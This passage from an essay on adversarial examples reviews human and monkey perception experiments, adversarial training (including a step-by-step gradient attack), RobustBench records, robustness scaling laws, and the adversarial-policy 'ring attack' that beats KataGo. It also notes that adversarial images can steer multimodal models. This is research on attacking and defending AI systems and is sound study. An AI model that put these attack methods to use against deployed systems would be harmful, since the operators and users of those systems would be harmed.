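The researchers made the test deliberately hard by choosing, by eye, rival labels that suited the pictures. But the network was nearly certain of its answers even with all 1,000 labels available, including those rivals. People could see features that narrowed down the options but did not point to a single answer. In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images that networks labelled confidently, and people matched none of them to the networks' label more often than chance. People were no more likely to agree with the networks on images that fooled at least nine out of ten of them.

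Even if people guessed the machine's labels perfectly, that would not show that the images fool them. In the test with digits, people had to say what the image might be other than the digit they actually saw. Zhou and Firestone preferred to compare the images to clouds rather than optical illusions, since a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. They also doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the panda photograph, and suggested that the limits of the eye might explain why. Their results are good evidence that some fooling images resemble their labels in ways people can see, but they reveal little about the panda photograph.

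### A slight lean with time to look

Veerabadran and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, ran a test closer to the panda example. They used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and people could look for as long as they liked. People made few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 steps. To detect a weaker influence, the team showed two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same original object, so people could not choose between them on that basis.

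About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- In the first, both pictures showed a cat, and the team had perturbed one to make networks more confident of "cat" and the other to make them less so. People might simply have preferred the sharper picture.
- In the second, the picture showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation reversed left to right. This matched the strength of the two perturbations, but one might still have been easier to notice.
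- In the third, one version of an omelette, for example, had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions asked which was more like a cat and others which was more like a truck. People's answers changed with the question, so they were not always picking the more distorted picture.

In all three experiments, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks'. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people chose the expected picture roughly 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the others. In the third experiment, with perturbations of 2 steps, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

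The gap is larger than it looks from these percentages, because guessing alone would give 50%. If the perturbation determines the answer on a share p of trials and the rest are guesses, the expected answer comes up 50% + p/2 of the time. That makes p about 4% for people and 71% for the network. Access to gradients cannot explain this difference, because the attacker had none from either the people or the test network. But the test network was much more like the networks used for the attack than a person is.

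This result corrects Goodfellow's 2015 argument on one point. Adversarial examples do carry over to people, as his reasoning about transfer would predict if brains and networks had something in common. But the effect is far too small for anyone to experience as an illusion.

### Sensitive neurons in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys partly avoid the problem of the missing gradient. For *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps monkeys recognise objects. They used a network as a rough model of these sites to calculate perturbations, showed a monkey each altered picture for 100 milliseconds, and used the recorded responses to improve the model. After six days of this, the smallest perturbations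 affected the neurons much more than they had at first.

The team measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On this scale, turning one black pixel white has size 1.73, and changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255, as in the panda photograph, has size of about 1.5. In a separate test, 50 people tried to detect perturbations of size 1 and were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

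The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the corresponding units of an ordinary network, as one would expect if primate vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. A perturbation of just over 2.5 could make a site respond as strongly to pictures from the category that normally excited it least as to those that normally excited it most. The neurons may be more sensitive than these results show, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them.

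Guo and colleagues asked how vision could be so stable if its parts are so sensitive. They suggested that vision may be less stable than it seems, or that later processing may correct the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there was no paradox, because if the brain recognises objects from the joint activity of many neurons, an attack can change one neuron's response without changing what the animal sees. They assumed that the monkey had not been fooled, which the experiment had not tested.

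Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, later showed that such control can be precise. In six experiments with three monkeys, nearly invisible changes to pictures raised the activity of chosen sites, sometimes beyond the range that ordinary pictures produced, with much weaker effects on neighbouring sites. The team also made a small group of sites spell "MIT" in their pattern of activity over a series of pictures. This study also measured neurons and not what the animals saw, so both show that part of the visual system is vulnerable, but not that an animal would mistake a panda for a gibbon.

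### When people do misread the picture

The largest effects on people come from images made with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds. Participants then had unlimited time to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird, fish and insect. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on their answers. With perturbations of size 30 from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbations were designed to suggest a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

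Random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising objects, and blending in a photograph of the target category within the same limit had no effect. The results also changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. With these images, many people report the wrong object, and an attacker can choose which one.

It is less clear whether this counts as being fooled. Size 30 is about 20 times the panda perturbation and changes each pixel value by about 20 steps on average. Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, had pointed out that above size 20 anyone can change what people see by pasting an object into the picture. If the altered picture contains a recognisable dog, a person who answers "dog" has made no mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could say their participants were wrong because people given more time still saw the original object. Gaziv and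 colleagues did not test viewing times beyond 800 milliseconds. They did find that the effect begins at smaller sizes. People chose the target 10% of the time at about size 9, which is still around six times the panda perturbation.

Two papers suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on features that people use too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a fairly robust classifier, in which each pixel value could change by at most 8 steps. The successful perturbations "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well, though this was an informal observation on small pictures. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compares models of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Tiny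 perturbations moved the models' responses in brain-like directions only when the models were built on robust networks.

Even so, robust networks are poor at predicting how people label images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) tested them with 1,008 artificial pictures. An image generator produced each picture, and a search adjusted it until two robust networks gave it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks used in the search matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

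The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because average agreement has to be 50% whenever two networks disagree and a person must side with one of them. It is more informative that none of the four networks agreed with people more often than the others did, since a network that classified the pictures as people do would have. Better evidence comes from 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

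Reznik and colleagues also recall Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own vulnerabilities, which remain hidden because attacks are so hard to aim at one person. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes an early attempt to target individuals, using networks tuned to each participant's answers. The tuning improved the networks' predictions by only about 2%, so they are still far from identifying one person's vulnerabilities.

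### How much of the illusion reply survives

The modest form of the reply holds because it requires only one example of a creature that understands something and is still fooled by a picture of it. Ordinary illusions provide examples, and so do the people who briefly mistook a perturbed image of a spider for a snake.

Present evidence is against the stronger claim that the panda error is an illusion of the kind people have. No experiment has made people misread a photograph after a change as small as the panda perturbation when they had time to look. In forced-choice tests, such changes shift people's answers by only a few percentage points. Critics can fairly say that ordinary networks are far easier to fool in this way than people are.

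No experiment has yet shown how people would fare against an attack designed for them. Every test on people used images calculated from networks, which may miss the brain's own weak points. So we do not know how often a determined search would fool a system that understands, and the panda's value as evidence depends on that rate. The monkey experiments come closest to such a search, and they give some reason to expect that a search aimed at people would find weak points.

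The experiments also suggest that people resist these images for reasons that have little to do with understanding what the pictures show. Critics, including Bengio in his lion example, assume that understanding protects people. The panda perturbation is too faint for the eye to pass on to the brain, whatever the viewer knows about pandas. Veerabadran and colleagues list other differences that might protect people, including richer visual experience, a sense of depth, goals besides naming things, and feedback connections in the brain. Some of these could be part of understanding, but feedback could stabilise vision even in an animal with no concept of a panda.

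The same difficulty arises with Guo and colleagues' finding that units in adversarially trained networks resisted small perturbations slightly better than the monkey's neurons did. Few people would conclude that those networks understand objects better than a monkey does. The strongest hint in the critics' favour is that the errors Elsayed and colleagues induced in people mostly disappeared when people had time to look. Extra time lets people use what they know, but it also lets the visual system finish processing the image, and nobody has yet separated the two effects.

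## Is the weakness peculiar to deep learning, and can it be repaired?

People can recognise a panda despite changes that fool a network, so it is possible for one system to recognise objects and resist such changes. Marcus and Chollet concluded that machines will need more than deep learning to do both. The fact that deep networks are fooled is not enough to support that conclusion. Some other method would have to recognise objects about as well as deep networks do and be harder to fool, and attempts to repair deep networks would have to fail. Engineers have put far more work into repairing deep networks than into developing alternatives.

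### Other methods are easy to fool too

In *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* (KDnuggets, 2015), Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student in San Diego, answered the first wave of press coverage by arguing that nearly all machine learning has the same problem. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. With thousands of inputs, an attacker can reverse the answer by pushing one of them to an extreme value, and a person who looks at only a few inputs will not notice. A decision tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions, and changing one answer can send an example down the wrong branch. Fooling images also have a counterpart in text, since a program that sorts documents by topic may treat a jumble of words just as it treats a real article.

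Lipton thought the images were shocking only to people who expected the networks to think like humans. He conceded that images differ from his examples because a pixel can't take an extreme value. His examples depend on a large change that the viewer happens to miss, whereas the viewer can see every pixel of the panda photograph.

Experiments on images gave better evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to deep learning. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a shallow linear classifier on 99.9% of handwritten digits with the perturbation that fooled a deep network on 89.4%. By 2015 Goodfellow had produced adversarial examples for every kind of model he had tested, including nearest neighbour, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. He also corrected Lipton's reassurance that an attacker needs access to the model. Adversarial examples carry over between models, so an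 attacker can train a substitute and use it to find examples that fool the original.

These results weaken the claim that deep learning is the wrong method, but not the claim that the networks lack understanding. Nobody thinks logistic regression has a concept of a panda, so its failure on adversarial examples doesn't help show that a deep network has one. Lipton did agree with Marcus that observers had given the networks too much credit.

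Goodfellow and colleagues reply that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist perturbation. Their reply rests on a theorem that even one hidden layer, with enough units, can approximate any function as closely as one likes. A deep network can therefore keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, which a linear classifier cannot do. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, and nothing in ordinary training favors one.

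One of their models, a radial basis function network, responded to attacks more sensibly. It compares an image with stored points and assigns high confidence only when the image is near one of them. The attack still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network had low confidence in its wrong answers. However, it generalized poorly, because its units cannot handle much variation in how an object looks. When the team tried to build deep versions, the ones that resisted attack made many errors even on their training images. The team suspected a basic tension between making models linear enough to train easily and making them nonlinear enough to resist perturbations.

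Goodfellow called the problem "recalcitrant" and listed remedies that had failed, including averaging several models, averaging several glimpses of a picture, and classifying with a generative model. The last failure counts against the hope of Nguyen and colleagues that a model that could estimate how probable an image is might discount strange ones.

### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun proposed

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told the journal PNAS in 2019 that adversarial examples were "probably quite profound". In a conference talk the next year, reported in TechTalks' *Understanding the limits of CNNs, one of AI's greatest achievements*, he took them as evidence that convolutional networks, the standard type for images, are "using very different information from us to recognize images". He added that the networks are not wrong, but that this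 difference leads them to generalize differently.

Hinton's complaint was that a convolutional network can recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture but does badly when the object is rotated or much larger. A graphics program can draw a car from any angle because it stores the car as a set of parts, records each wheel's position relative to the car, and recalculates the positions for each view. Hinton wanted networks that run this process backwards, from the picture to the parts and then to the whole, and he called them capsule networks. A capsule is a group of neurons that detects an object or part together with properties such as its position and orientation.

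If a network recognises a panda only when ears, eyes and limbs fit together correctly, an attacker has to mislead it about several parts in a consistent way. That is a reason to expect more resistance, and Hinton claimed no more than that, saying he "would like to think" that adversarial examples are linked to the missing geometry. He had called capsules "a much more robust way to detect objects" in the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI* (2017). By 2019 his colleague Nicholas Frosst was presenting a version meant to deflect adversarial examples, according to Synced (2019).

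Bengio's diagnosis, that networks cannot pick out which features matter, was close to the critics' own. He debated Marcus in Montreal on 23 December 2019, and AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed about terminology and the history of the field. Before the debate, Bengio had said in an interview that he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and learning about causes, which Marcus welcomed in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*.

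A prediction that deep learning will never be robust can be tested only if it specifies what the networks are supposed to lack, because people disagree about what counts as deep learning. Marcus recalls in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange* that Bengio described deep learning as committed only to being neurologically based. Under that definition, almost any repaired network would still count as deep learning, but under a narrower one, such as layers trained on labelled examples, the same network could count as a replacement for it.

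In 2021 the three prizewinners, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, wrote in *Deep Learning for AI* that there are "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They listed deep learning's weakness when conditions change as one of these. They called it unrealistic to assume, as the usual theory does, that test cases come from the same source as the training examples. In their view, networks that give objects and parts their own frames of reference "should be far less vulnerable to directed adversarial attacks". They also wanted networks to gain the strengths of symbolic AI, such as handling abstract variables, while still computing with lists of numbers instead of explicit symbols.

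LeCun was especially concerned with learning without labels. The joint article says that training on labels or rewards often produces systems that are brittle outside a narrow domain, and it favours training networks to fill in missing parts of their input. It does not claim that this protects them against adversarial examples. Li and colleagues later found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, which gives some reason to think this approach might help.

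By 2021 the best-known proponents of deep learning agreed with the critics that more data and computing power would not be enough. The two sides differed over whether the missing abilities should come from explicit symbols or from better networks.

### Training against an attacker

The repair that engineers have studied most is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, adversarial training. Its modern form is a minimum over a maximum:

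min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, and E is the average over images x and their correct labels y. The maximum represents an attacker who picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image, and the minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low even under these attacks.

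Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it. In the version that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used on CIFAR-10, no pixel value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel value two steps in the direction that raises the loss.
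3. Pull back any value that has moved more than eight steps from the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been ten moves.

The network then trains on the result with the correct label. The fast gradient sign method is the case with a single move. With ten moves, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

Adversarial training needs to search for the worst-case change, because random changes mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, the fast gradient sign method still fooled those networks 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

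Goodfellow at first thought that resistance and ordinary accuracy would improve together. They did on handwritten digits, where adversarial training cut the error rate on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84% in one network and from 1.14% to about 0.78% in a larger one. The results were different for photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and the table gives the averages for three of its four tests. The gap between robust and ordinary models of the same design covers only models for which Bunzel found a figure for exactly that design.

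| Photographs and largest change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy of robust models | Accuracy under attack | Gap in ordinary accuracy to the same design without adversarial training | Gap in ordinary accuracy to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

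Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points or less. The gap between a robust model and an ordinary one of the same design better measures how much adversarial training lowers performance, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs and sometimes from far more data.

On Ilyas and colleagues' account, non-robust features help a network classify ordinary photographs, so a network that learns to ignore them should be less accurate on those photographs. The loss of accuracy then comes partly from making the network use the kinds of evidence that people use.

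Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the network trained on. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues warned in the 2019 Nature feature that learning to withstand one kind of attack could weaken a network against others. A critic can fairly say that someone who understood pandas would not need separate practice with each kind of change.

### The record since 2018

Early defences often seemed to work only because researchers had tested them with weak attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking, therefore tests every defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also records any stronger attack that succeeds. Its main list uses CIFAR-10 and allows each pixel value to change by up to eight steps, about eight times the size of the panda perturbation, though the photographs are much smaller.

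The table shows the best result for each year in which somebody improved on the earlier entries.

| Year | Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
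| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The share of photographs on which an attack succeeds, or the network is wrong even without one, has fallen from 100% to 26%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose over the same years, so robust networks now sacrifice less of it on this test. But the gains have slowed, from more than 15 points in a single year to fewer than 8 points between 2020 and 2024. When Bunzel surveyed the ranking in July 2026, its newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. That may reflect a limit, or researchers may just have moved on to other systems.

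Some entries at the bottom of the list show why the standard attack was necessary. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 had about 90% accuracy or more on ordinary photographs but fell below 2% under attack, one of them to zero. Another scored 18.5% against AutoAttack and 7.4% against a stronger combination of attacks. Even a good score shows only that the known attacks failed. One network in the list provably resists every permitted change on 32% of the photographs, but it labels fewer than half of all the photographs correctly when nobody attacks.

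The results also get worse as the task gets harder. With 100 classes instead of ten, the highest accuracy under attack listed on RobustBench is 42.7%, for a network that is 75.2% accurate on ordinary photographs.

This record bears on Mitchell's claim that such failures come from a lack of understanding. Nobody gave these networks common sense, causal models or a body. They still only sort images into ten categories, yet the best of them resists an attack on nearly three quarters of the photographs, compared with none for an undefended network. A good part of the weakness can therefore be repaired without understanding in any rich sense, though the critics' claim could still hold for the rest.

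### How far scale can go

The best network in the table came from the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which set out to learn whether robustness was only a matter of scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable numbers on 5 million to 100 million artificial photographs, which an image generator had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the results. If the artificial photographs were as good as real ones, it would be

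L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is a loss that combines errors on ordinary and attacked photographs, N is the size of the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, the loss that would remain after unlimited training with the same method.

The formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher. Training with more computation, on 300 million artificial images, produced the record of 73.7%, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images.

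The same formula implies that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record network used more than 10^21, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of nearly a billion, and its exact value is unreliable. Even so, the estimate makes it very unlikely that scaling up the methods of 2024 would be enough to solve the problem.

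Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling came partly from the test. They asked three members of their own team to label the altered versions of the 2,629 photographs on which the attack had succeeded against their best network. The three labelled about 64% correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other photographs correctly, their overall score would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

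Many of the altered photographs no longer showed the object named in their labels. The team classed 727 as invalid because too few of the participants, who included GPT-4 as well as people, could reliably identify the object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, so most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks can change what people see.

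| Test images | Record network | People, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Without the invalid ones | 79.5% | 96.5% |

About 7 of the 26 points that the network lost therefore came from invalid pictures. The remaining gap of 17 points is real, but its size is uncertain. The sample was only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the network, which gave the people an advantage. The photographs are also tiny, and people made some mistakes even on the unaltered versions.

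### More time to think, and models that read and see

Networks in the ranking answer after one pass through their layers. Tsotsos had suggested that a network should be able to take a second look, and Elsayed and colleagues found that people mostly recover from the effect of adversarial images when they have time. In 2025, Wojciech Zaremba, who was on the team that discovered adversarial examples in 2013, and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more time also helps machines. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, language models that reason in steps before answering. In many of their tests, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero as the models used more computing time for reasoning, without adversarial training.

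Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of extra computing during training, whereas here the extra computing comes when the model answers. The results are encouraging for proponents, since the models are deep networks, but there were exceptions, and the tests dealt mainly with text. Reasoning can help a model notice that an instruction is out of place. It may help less if the perturbation has already corrupted the information the model receives from a picture, just as a person cannot correct a misprinted telephone number by thinking harder.

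GPT-4 offers limited evidence about models that handle both text and pictures. It correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629 photographs that had fooled the record network, compared with 64% for people and 10% expected by chance. The attack had not targeted GPT-4, so the figure does not show how well it would withstand one that did. Luke Bailey and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that adversarial images can control the behaviour of models that generate text from pictures, so the newer design did not remove the weakness. The ranking does not include the multimodal models in use in 2026, so its figures do not apply to them.

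### Has any other method done better?

The evidence so far has gone against the prediction that only a different architecture could fix the weakness, but the question remains open. All the record networks in the table are wide residual networks, a family that dates from 2016. They improved through larger sizes, better training and more data. The best transformers in the ranking, which use the design behind modern language models, reached 57.6% in 2022, when a residual network had already reached 66.6%. Those transformers were deliberately trained with a simple method, so the comparison shows only that switching to another successful design does not automatically protect a network, not that transformers are worse.

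None of the 99 entries is a capsule network, a symbolic program or a hybrid of networks and explicit rules. Submission is voluntary, so their absence doesn't show that they are less robust. But a claim that they are more robust needs a test of this kind, which also reports ordinary accuracy and uses attackers who know how the defence works. Several defences in the list seemed to work until such attackers tested them.

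Symbolic programs have a more basic difficulty with photographs. TechTalks recounts that early researchers tried to write rules for vision and had very limited success, because much of what the visual system does is hard to break into explicit rules. A program that cannot recognise pandas even in unaltered photographs is not a useful comparison.

Hybrids avoid this difficulty by leaving perception to a deep network, so they may inherit its weakness. If the network labels a panda as a gibbon, the system will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong animal. Rules could help by checking the label against other evidence, such as the animal's round black ears, but only if the attacker hasn't also fooled the part of the system that detects ears. Similarly, an attacker might be able to fool the detection of parts in Hinton's capsules.

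Marcus made the fullest case for hybrids in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He argued that there is "no hope" of robust intelligence without systems that build detailed internal models of the world and reason over them. But he defined robustness broadly. His opening examples are a school bus lying on its side in the snow, which a network failed to recognise, and the sentence about Jeff Dean that misled a reading program. He also cited GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrongly stated where someone had left their dry cleaning.

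Marcus could cite a case where symbolic rules clearly handle unfamiliar inputs better. A network that had learned to copy only even numbers got odd ones wrong, while a program with the rule "the output equals the input" copies any number. But the rule works because a person has already identified the inputs as digits and stated how the output relates to them. It doesn't show how a system should get from 150,528 pixel values to "panda". Later language models can also handle questions like the one about the dry cleaning, which counts against his prediction that systems without explicit models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

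Critics therefore have good evidence that ordinary deep networks are fragile and that the best repair so far is incomplete and has significant drawbacks. They do not yet have evidence that their preferred methods would be less fragile at the same task. Until someone builds a hybrid that labels photographs as well as a deep network and resists the same attacks, adversarial examples justify looking for better methods but not preferring any particular one.

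## Can a system be easily fooled and still highly capable?

Repairs to deep networks remain incomplete, so it matters how capable a network can become while still being easy to fool. Some critics predicted that a lack of understanding would limit AI's abilities. The board game Go is a better test of that prediction than image classification. Image classifiers do only one thing and are not far better at it than people, whereas Go programs play far above the human level and every game has a winner.

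### A weak player that beats the strongest program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory and capturing enemy stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and later programs are stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

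KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, adding one position at a time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, while training continually adjusted its network to match the moves the search preferred and to predict who would win.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat this one opponent:

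1. The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it took KataGo's likely replies from KataGo's own network.
3. Whenever it began to win regularly, the team gave it a harder opponent, first with later versions of KataGo and then with more search.

The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position, but it had no access to the weights, so unlike the panda attack, it could not calculate a gradient. It was also limited to legal moves.

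The first adversary exploited the rules computers use to score Go. It secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game, and under those rules the stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, because human players would have agreed that KataGo had won. The team wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

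Training an adversary against the patched program produced a different and more serious attack. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo's network rates such a group as almost impossible to capture. Its estimate of KataGo's chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the group.

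| Positions KataGo searched before each move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move, and its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

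KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, yet the adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. No single scale of playing strength can fit all these results.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the ring attack by hand. He won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. In a match in early 2023, he won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

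### Three defences that failed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching a superhuman Go program to defend against the ring attack, which a novice can easily learn to do.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already introduced the first defense in December 2022, when he began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat them. One won 91% of games against the version from December 2023, which searched 512 positions per move, by using a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. Another used a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

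For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds of an arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The final KataGo could beat the adversaries it had trained against, but the last adversary, trained against this version, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defender, won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

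The third defence used a different type of network. Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to a ring attack. They now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. If both players have the same blind spot, neither will exploit it, so training won't correct it.

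All three defences increased the computation needed for an attack, and KataGo needed little computation to learn to resist any attack it had practised against. But it did not learn the general lesson that a person takes from one explanation. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough variety of attacks might still produce a fully robust program, but in their arms race finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

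### Did KataGo understand Go?

In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on massive data without depth. He took Pelrine's victory as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will generalize to new circumstances. Stuart Russell, one of Wang's co-authors, also thought people had been too quick to credit machines with superhuman intelligence.

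The papers themselves draw the narrower conclusion that greater ability does not automatically bring robustness. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave says the team has started calling such programs "typically superhuman". Wu calls them superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

The ring attack on KataGo is better evidence of missing understanding than the panda image. Although a search found the attack, people can carry it out from a short description, and amateurs do not fall for it. It also still worked after repeated attempts to train KataGo against it. This is good evidence that KataGo has no general grasp of when an opponent can capture a group of stones.

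The attack is much weaker evidence that KataGo understands nothing about Go. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to a late layer, where a few channels diverged sharply. Training against the attack changed those same channels. This looks more like a local fault in a network that otherwise evaluates positions well than a general lack of understanding. KataGo must also assess the safety of most ordinary groups correctly, or it could not beat professionals.

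KataGo therefore shows that strength against ordinary opponents, strength against an opponent looking for weaknesses, and understanding do not always go together, though people usually expect them to. Its victories before 2022 did not mean that it knew how to protect a ring of stones, nor did its later defeats mean that it wasn't strong. But Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it without limit, so the case does not show that fragile systems can excel at less orderly work.

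### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Unlike KataGo, which cannot explain what makes a group safe, language models can give explanations, so researchers can more directly compare what they appear to know with what they do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, taking up the image of the Potemkin village that Goodfellow and colleagues had applied to classifiers.

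Their argument begins with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Write f for an interpretation of a concept, which marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

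if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

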